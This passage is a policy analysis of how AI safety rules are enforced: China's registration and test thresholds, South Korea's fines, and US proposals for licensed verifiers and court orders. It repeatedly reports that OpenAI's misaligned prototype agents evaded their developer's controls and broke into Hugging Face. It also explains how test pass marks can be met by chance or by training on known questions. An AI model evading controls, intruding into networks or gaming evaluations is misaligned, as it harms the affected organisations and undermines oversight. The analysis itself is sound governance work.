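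Events that same week showed how much the outside layer depends on the company. On 30 September, OpenAI said it had notified 100 organisations that its misaligned models might have affected. Duball also relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research during their review of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken company rules. That may be true, but employees at any signatory may still become more cautious about what they tell an auditor. California's SB 53 does not protect whistleblowers who report to outside evaluators.

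One possible legal consequence is a case brought by the FTC, which has often treated a broken public promise, such as a privacy policy that a company did not follow, as deception. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls and no auditor had done so, the FTC could bring a case under existing law. It would have a much weaker case against a company that hired an undemanding auditor, since the accord does not define an adequate audit. The FTC would also have to act against companies that the president has praised for their "tremendous self-policing".

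The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the accord, Congress or regulators might eventually turn its measures into law. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called agreement in Congress "elusive", although members have introduced several bills that would require audits or inspections.

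## China: security self-assessment and registration before release

Before a company offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China, it must assess the service's security and register it with the state. The company runs the tests itself, as developers do under the EU's Code of Practice, but Chinese officials can also question the model themselves and refuse to register the service.

### Which services have to register

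Seven government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) in July 2023. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an English translation. The Measures apply to companies that use AI to generate text, images, audio or video for the public, including through an API. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase vague enough to cover almost any chatbot open to the public.

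The Measures exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. They would therefore not cover a break-in during an internal test, like OpenAI's, although China's Cybersecurity Law bans illegal intrusion into other people's networks. The national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can ask other agencies to block a service based abroad if it breaks the rules.

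### From the test report to the register

The procedure has four steps:

1. The company assesses the service, or commissions an outside body to do so, and writes a report.
2. It sends the report and supporting documents to the CAC's provincial office, with accounts that let officials try the model.
3. The provincial office reviews the application and passes it up to the national CAC.
4. If the CAC accepts the application, it publishes the service's name and number on its website.

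A company that only calls a registered model through an API follows a lighter procedure and registers with the local office, according to 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a Guangzhou city government guide. The guide also describes a separate filing for the service's algorithm, which includes another self-assessment. Under the general rule, companies have ten working days after launch to submit that filing.

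China's main procedure works much like a licence in practice, because the state punishes companies that launch without it. Its legal name is "filing", a word that normally means notifying an authority rather than asking its permission.

### What the company has to test

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets out the tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei were among the companies that helped draft the standard. It is formally a recommendation, but according to its introduction it supports the filing process, so applicants have good reason to follow it.

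| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
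| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on text. Its staff read 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, of which at most 160 may contain banned content. They then ask the model 1,000 questions, and at most 100 answers may be unacceptable. They must judge the model's original answers, so a filter that catches bad answers before users see them does not help the model pass.

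In the refusal tests, the model must decline at least 285 of 300 improper questions and may decline no more than 15 of 300 proper ones. The proper questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by training the model to refuse all political questions.

A model just below the pass mark can still pass by chance. If a model would answer 89 percent of all possible test questions acceptably, it would still reach the required 900 acceptable answers in a random sample of 1,000 about one time in six. A company that tested such a model on four separate samples and reported the best result would pass slightly more than half the time.

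The pass marks also apply to average scores across many subjects. A question bank of the minimum size has 2,000 questions, and as few as 50 may concern the promotion of terrorism. A sample of 1,000 would then include about 25 of them, and a model that failed every one would lose only 2.5 percentage points. It would lose about 4 points in the refusal test if that test's bank were also the minimum size. Such a model could still pass both tests if it did well on everything else.

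### What the state's review adds

The company writes its own question bank, so it can train the model on the test questions. Officials can expose this by asking questions the company has not seen. Their review resembles the re-checks that made auditors in Gujarat more honest, but it happens before the service launches. Under Article 19 of the Measures, the authorities can also inspect a service after launch and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms.

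Under prior approval, a developer must wait for the state's permission before it launches. A shortage of officials would therefore delay a launch in China, whereas in the EU it favours the developer, who may sell a model unless the Commission finds a reason to intervene. The Chinese state also does not need to prove a violation to keep a service off the market, which removes two of the steps that make p, the chance of a penalty, so low elsewhere.

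The disadvantage is that the state can refuse a safe service as easily as a dangerous one. The Measures set no deadline for a decision and list no grounds for refusal. The register shows only services that passed, so outsiders cannot calculate how many applications fail.

The CAC has nonetheless accepted a rapidly growing number of services. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives 302 at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 a year later. The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 1,245 as of 31 October 2026. By then, local offices had registered another 955 applications that call a registered model.

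The CAC accepted 133 of the services in September and October, more than two a day. At that pace, officials may be relying heavily on the companies' own reports. The CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing in those months, although developers update their models often. The national standard requires a new in-house assessment after an important update, so companies seem to do much of the later checking themselves.

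### Warnings, fines and closure

Article 21 of the Measures requires the authorities to punish a violation under whichever existing law covers it. If no law does, they can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to fix the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they must order it to suspend the service.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, sets larger penalties. The table shows those in Article 69, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The article covers network operators that fail to stop, delete or report banned content, and is probably the most relevant to a chatbot.

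| Severity | Fine for the company | Fine for the managers responsible | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Optional, 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | None | Warning, public criticism and an order to correct the problem |
| Serious, or the company refuses to correct it | 500,000 to 2 million yuan | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan | The authorities may suspend the business, close the app or revoke a licence |
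| Exceptionally severe consequences | 2 million to 10 million yuan | 200,000 to 1 million yuan | The authorities must order a suspension, a closure or the loss of a licence |

Ten million yuan is about $1.43 million, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The same summary says the amendment raised the maximum fine for an ordinary operator that neglects network security from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan if the consequences are grave. The law also lets the authorities reduce or waive a penalty in some circumstances.

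Even the largest fine would not deter the invented firm, which would gain 200 million (here in yuan) by skipping its tests, but closure might. If half of its turnover came from the chatbot, as in the example of the American ban, eight days offline would cost it more than 200 million in sales. The fines on managers also penalize the people who decide whether to run the tests.

A missing registration is easy to detect. The CAC requires an application to display the name and number of the registered model it uses, so a customer, a rival or an app store can check them against the register. It is much harder to find out whether a registered company reported its test results honestly.

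### App stores as enforcers

App stores were removing unregistered services before the Measures took effect. In July 2023, a leading store told the makers of nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps that they lacked the required permits and took the apps down (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*). App stores now have a financial reason to check, because Article 69 applies the same penalties to a store that knowingly leaves an app with banned content on sale.

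App stores can screen thousands of apps without using the regulator's staff. They also have reason to be overcautious, since a store loses little by rejecting one app but risks a fine by keeping it. Removal from a store does less harm to a company whose customers use its website or API.

### The 2026 campaigns

In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against misuse of AI. The first phase targeted unregistered models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. 崔 (2026), in *1.4万余款AI产品、2.6万余个账号被处置！网信办出手了*, reports that by July the authorities had acted against more than 26,000 accounts and more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. They had also removed more than 6 million pieces of content and nine open-source datasets. Huawei began checking registrations and labels in its app store.

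The second phase concentrated on false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to children. By early September the authorities had removed another 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to CAC figures reported by Xinhua. App stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo were re-testing samples of the apps they already offered.

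These totals show that the state can act on a far larger scale than any other authority in this comparison has. But they combine unregistered products with many other violations and don't include the number of fines. Most of the effort went into content and accounts, so the totals are little evidence of how the CAC would treat a leading developer that falsified its tests.

Individual cases suggest that the first penalty for skipping the assessment can be mild. 新华网's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes ten recent cases, two of which concern AI services:

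- A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions to several AI models, without a security assessment. It received a warning and an order to correct the problem and discipline those responsible.
- A company in Sichuan offered a chatbot and image generator inside WeChat without the required labels, and had not met the assessment rules. The regulator ordered it offline.

Neither company was fined, but six of the other eight were, for failings such as leaked data and hacked websites. Both AI companies appear to be small operators that resold or repackaged AI services. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a debate over whether Chinese regulators are putting AI "in chains" or giving it a "helping hand". The growing register and the mild first penalty somewhat support the "helping hand" view,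 at least for companies that keep banned content out of their products.

### What the tests cover

The national standard lists 31 risks for developers to test:

- eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the political system, promoting terrorism or spreading harmful falsehoods;
- nine are kinds of discrimination;
- five are commercial violations, such as infringing copyright;
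- seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation;
- two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice.

None of them measures whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into a company's network or evade its developer's control. Instructions for a weapon might count as content that endangers national security, but a sample of ordinary answers would not reveal how much the model could help a determined expert, or what it could do as an agent working alone for hours. A model as good at hacking as OpenAI's prototype could pass if its answers were acceptable.

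For computer security, the standard requires developers to audit their software, look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and monitor for attacks on the model. These measures do more to protect the service from attackers than to stop the model from harming people. CSET also doubts that the state can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

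Official guidance covers more than the tests do. In September 2025, Chinese cybersecurity and standards bodies published a second version of their voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control. The amended Cybersecurity Law commits the state in general terms to strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment" of AI, but the article containing this commitment does not specify which dangerous abilities developers should test for.

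The binding changes in 2026 mostly extended the system to new kinds of product. Rules for AI services that imitate human relationships took effect in July, and the CAC registered the first seven AI services that run on phones, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026). The digest also reports that China's main economic planning agency wants to speed up work on a general AI law. Such a law could add tests for dangerous abilities to the existing procedure, and the CAC would already have the power to delay a release until the developer passed them.

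### South Korea's small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers more subjects than China's tests but has far weaker sanctions. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and set up a system for handling safety incidents. They report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT but do not need its approval before release. Companies must also tell users when a product relies on generative AI, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

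The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, so it would take 10,000 fines to cancel a gain of $200 million. A company can be fined for failing to inform users, failing to appoint a representative, or disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that neglects its risk assessment therefore faces no fine until the ministry has investigated and issued an order, and the developer has disobeyed it.

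The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so no company can be fined before late January 2027. Until then, it plans to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights, and to advise companies on how to comply. A grace period makes sense for start-ups that have never had to write a risk assessment. It makes little difference to the largest developers, because the fine is too small to influence a decision about a release. They have more to lose from the publicity of an official order, or from a Korean customer refusing to buy from a company that has broken the law.

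## Proposed US laws: licensed verifiers, inspectors in laboratories and court orders

Several proposals would write into US law the outside checks that the September accord leaves to each company. None binds a developer yet. Any federal bill that the current Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses, according to Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

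| Proposal | Main means of enforcement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | Licensed verifiers, with legal protection for developers they certify | Not enacted |
| SB 384, Virginia | Originally licensed verifiers, now only a study of them | Signed in April 2026 |
| Great American AI Act, US House | Licensed verifiers, civil penalties and injunctions | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
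| FRONTIER Act, US House | Licensed verifiers and emergency orders | Introduced and sent to committee in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Unlicensed evaluators and court orders | No sponsor; Anthropic plans to revise it |
| Dario Amodei's outline | Evaluators inside laboratories, limits on training, a waiting period | An essay, not a bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, US Congress | A ban on certain kinds of AI | Introduced in September 2026, not passed |

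### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed licensed private regulators for AI in 2019 and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves have a conflict of interest. Their scheme has four steps:

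1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve it.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators, which sets detailed requirements and checks that the company meets them.
4. The government monitors the regulators and withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcome.

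Because these private regulators compete for clients, they have a reason to look for cheaper and less intrusive methods. One might replace slow document reviews with automatic monitoring without waiting for a legislature to change the law. American bills based on this idea call such regulators independent verification organisations (IVOs).

### What certification would earn a developer

Under SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, the attorney general would have licensed the verifiers. Certification was voluntary, so the bill offered certified developers protection from lawsuits. Developers would presumably have paid the verifier. The protection varied between versions of the bill, from a full defence against claims for injury or property damage to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove.

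Suppose a certified model damages a hospital's computers. Under a full defence, the developer could win by producing a valid certificate. Under a presumption, the hospital could still win, but it would have to prove that the developer was careless despite the verifier's approval, and most of the evidence would be inside the company.

The attorney general could have withdrawn a verifier's licence if the verifier misled the state about its methods, repeatedly failed to follow them, lost its independence from the industry or let its methods become obsolete. A verifier could also have lost its licence if a model it had certified caused significant harm.

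Legal protection can be worth far more than an audit costs. If a developer faces claims of $100 million and certification cuts its chance of losing from 50 to 10 percent, the certificate is worth $40 million on average. The developer would willingly pay a verifier $1 million for it, and has a strong reason to choose one that will not refuse to certify it.

Virginia's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced, would have created a similar framework for verifiers under the state's information technology agency. *Chapter 426*, the version the General Assembly enacted, only requires a legislative commission to study whether such a framework is feasible. If the commission recommends one, it must also examine how the state could license verifiers. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026.

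The study passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026), a group that promotes the idea. Those votes do not show that legislators would support compulsory verification, since the study places no requirements on companies.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have put forward the most developed federal proposal. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to act.

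The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft published in June 2026, would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and undergo third-party audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would license the verifiers. This would be CAISI's first supervisory role.

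The draft called for two audits a year and a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *A view from DC*, by the privacy association IAPP. A developer that went a year without a required audit could owe up to $365 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. At the maximum rate, the expected penalty for a single violation would equal the hypothetical firm's gain of 200 million after 200 days if the firm was certain to pay, or after 1,600 days if its chance of paying was one in eight.

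The draft also protected the verifiers from lawsuits. This could make them more willing to criticise a developer, since auditors of online platforms seem to have withheld opinions partly because they feared liability. But it would also remove one deterrent to careless work.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the part on foundation models as the FRONTIER Act. The bill had six sponsors, three from each party (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

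*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes a system in which an under secretary would license and oversee verifiers. Each "very large" developer would have to retain one for continuous assessment, and the verifier could see unredacted records at any time. It could hire specialists for parts of the work but would remain responsible for all of it.

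The act differs from the Illinois audit law mainly in what the verifier judges. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text on the site of the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, has verifiers assess whether a developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A verifier could therefore conclude that a developer's promise is too weak, whereas an Illinois auditor should pass a developer that keeps a weak promise. Without a clear account of what counts as "acceptable", two competent verifiers could disagree, and a developer could hire the more generous one.

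A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development or use, according to BillTrack50. The power over development matters because a model can do harm without being on sale, as OpenAI's prototype did when it broke into Hugging Face. But the bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk is as high as SB 53's, so the break-in alone might not have justified an order.

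### Choosing the mildest verifier

A developer that picks its own verifier has a reason to pick a lenient one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI made this objection to Anthropic's draft bill, which has no licences. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports his prediction that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The false pollution reports in Gujarat suggest that licences alone would not prevent this.

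Hadfield and Clark answer that the government can withdraw a bad regulator's licence, so that the regulator loses all its clients at once. Suppose a verifier has five clients and makes a profit of 2 million a year from each. If one client threatens to leave over a critical report, softening the report saves 2 million, but losing the licence would cost 10 million. On one year's profit alone, softening the report pays only if the chance of losing the licence is below 20 percent.

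The threat is much less effective if all five clients demand leniency and can find it elsewhere. An honest verifier would then lose all its business anyway, so it would have little to lose by being lenient. The government therefore has to supervise every verifier closely enough that no developer can find a lenient one.

Catastrophes are also too rare to show which verifiers are good. If a careful verifier's clients had a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year, they would have a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. With a careless verifier and a yearly risk of 3 percent, they would still have a 74 percent chance. The government could not judge verifiers by waiting for accidents, as it might with self-driving cars. It would have to repeat some of their tests or test them on models with known flaws.

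Trahan's summary of the June draft also mentions rules by the secretary of commerce that would set minimum quality standards. If these rules covered audits, they would limit how far verifiers could compete by doing less work. Assigning verifiers to developers at random would address this more directly, but the FRONTIER Act leaves each developer to hire its own.

### Dario Amodei's outline

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on what a federal law should contain. It proposes five elements:

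- compulsory risk assessments;
- outside testing and auditing;
- evaluators embedded in each developer;
- a "speed limit" on using AI to build more capable AI;
- a way for the government to control the pace of development, including the power to block risky training.

Embedded evaluators would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic already has such an arrangement with METR but can end it at any time. A law could remove that option and require evaluators to give their full findings to a regulator. This would prevent a developer from keeping the most useful evidence to itself, as Anthropic did with much of METR's in November.

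The speed limit would make a developer wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as a first step. If a developer produced a new model every 120 days, the legal wait would take up half to three-quarters of that time, while Anthropic's would take up about 12 percent.

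In principle, an inspector could check the wait fairly easily by comparing the date when training finished with logs of when researchers first used the model. Deciding which models count as "much stronger" is harder. A developer could train a series of slightly better models and argue that none of them triggered the wait. It could also claim that an engineer who used the new model to fix ordinary software was not using it to build its successor. Evaluators with access to staff and computing records could investigate such claims, so the speed limit depends heavily on the inspectors.

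Blocking a training run would let the government act before a dangerous model exists, but officials would have to predict what the model could do from smaller models and the developer's plans. A developer could always argue that the prediction was wrong, and nobody could settle the matter without training the model.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company confirmed the draft and said it was based on proposals it had promoted since publishing its Advanced AI Framework in June (Anthropic, 2026). Rijo (2026) points out in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the 37-page text is unfinished and leaves many of the penalties blank. Without those figures, nobody can say whether the bill's fines would deter a developer.

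The draft covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Outside evaluators would assess the largest developers every 180 days. They would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, which Clark and Hadfield had relied on to keep private regulators honest. Hashim writes that the evaluators could certify their own fitness. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

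The Commerce Department could not stop a model by its own order. It would have to go through these steps:

1. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk reports it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
2. The department prepares its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator has said, and asks a federal court in Washington to act.
3. The court decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It must also consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.
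4. If the court agrees, it can suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

### What the government would have to prove

The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI's agents did evade their developer's controls, but the department would have struggled to show that they were about to cause harm on that scale. Even if tests showed that a model could give expert advice on making a biological weapon, a judge might not consider the risk "imminent" unless officials knew of someone planning an attack. By then, the plotter might already have the instructions.

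Judges often give weight to a government agency's expertise on technical questions. Under this draft, a judge with no technical staff would have to decide independently between the department's experts and the developer's experts, who have worked with the model for months. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, cited earlier as thezvi for his doubts about Anthropic's risk report, argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that the evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information inside the company.

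The rule on weighing harms also favours the developer. Suppose a model might cause a disaster costing 50 billion during the 45 days. If the hypothetical firm earns half its turnover of 20 billion from that model, the suspension would cost it about 1.2 billion in sales. On average, suspending the model would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster was above roughly 2.5 percent. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complained that the draft directs the court to consider the cost of blocking the model and not the cost of leaving it available. A judge could still consider the second cost, but the developer's lawyers would point out that the draft mentions only the first.

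Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended a meaningful burden of proof as protection against abuse. He compared the procedure to emergency court orders for dangerous workplaces and chemicals, but accepted that the burden must not be so high that the government can never use the power. Mowshowitz replied that workplace dangers are ordinary risks, while a mistake with a frontier model might be irreversible. He would let the government stop a model first and give the developer a quick hearing afterwards, which is closer to the FRONTIER Act.

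Anthropic had a particular reason to want a judge involved, because in June the government took Fable and Mythos off the market without identifying any rule the company had broken. The draft might not have prevented this, since Cimino said it would leave export controls in place. The government could avoid the court by using those controls again, at least if the courts accept that export controls cover access to a model.

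### The proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill's definitions would make existing systems illegal.

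Criminal penalties would threaten executives personally, but prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and a developer could dispute whether its model has a trait such as the ability to improve itself. A vague definition of such a trait could lead a court to reject a prosecution or cause careful companies to abandon harmless research.

A ban is easier to enforce when the prohibited conduct is visible. Large data centres are hard to hide, but much of their work is legal, so inspectors would need to know what each one is training. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Enforcing it would still require inspecting how developers use models internally.

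### Regulatory capture and weak rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, a term for a regulator serving the companies it is supposed to supervise. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) likewise asks who would gain most from the rules. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (National Review, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

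The charge is plausible for embedded evaluators, because Anthropic already has them and a law would impose new costs mainly on its rivals. It is less convincing for the speed limit, which would hold back Anthropic's own strongest models. A revenue threshold like the $500 million in Anthropic's draft also protects smaller companies, but gives growing companies a reason to avoid reaching it.

Safety advocates made almost the opposite complaint about the October draft. Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry", and Hashim concluded that Anthropic had put its business interests first. He objected that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. But he preferred the draft's treatment of computer security, escaped models and the risks of automated AI research to the FRONTIER Act's. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety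 backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to change the draft.

Both criticisms can be right, because a company might welcome rules it already follows and still resist giving the government much power to enforce them. Safety groups have also criticised proposals that did not come from a developer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes one group that thought the Great American AI Act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

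### What federal override would do to the states

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which is called preemption. The June draft would have restricted state laws on frontier models for three years. The FRONTIER Act would override state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting but leave consumer protection and child safety to the states.

One set of rules is cheaper for a developer to follow than several, but the states would lose much of the enforcement described earlier. California could probably no longer penalise a developer for breaking its published framework under SB 53. Illinois could lose its yearly audits before the first one takes place in 2028, and New York's new office could lose its incident reports. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would be safer because it relies on general laws, although OpenAI might argue that an order changing how it tests models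 amounts to a state safety rule.

Overriding state law also leaves fewer authorities able to act. Suppose a federal agency has a 30 percent chance of penalising a violation and a state attorney general has an independent 30 percent chance. The chance that at least one of them penalises it is 51 percent. If Congress removes the state's power to act, the federal penalty has to be 1.7 times as large to keep the violator's expected cost the same. A federal administration that dislikes regulation might choose not to enforce the law, and no state could enforce it instead.

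Anthropic's draft would go further than the FRONTIER Act by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Cimino conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. Later that month Anthropic told Governor Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block a dangerous model, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). That position is hard to reconcile with the draft it had given Congress.

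Congress could instead create what Parekh calls "a federal floor, not a ceiling", with minimum duties that states could exceed. This would not give developers the single national standard that makes federal regulation attractive to them, and Cimino said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a bill that does not limit the states. Others oppose overriding state laws, which Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called a "non-starter".

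The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the House version of the bill omits it. The bill will fail unless both chambers agree by 5 January 2027, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. In the US Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were preparing a separate safety bill in September. Sources told Gold (2026), for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.
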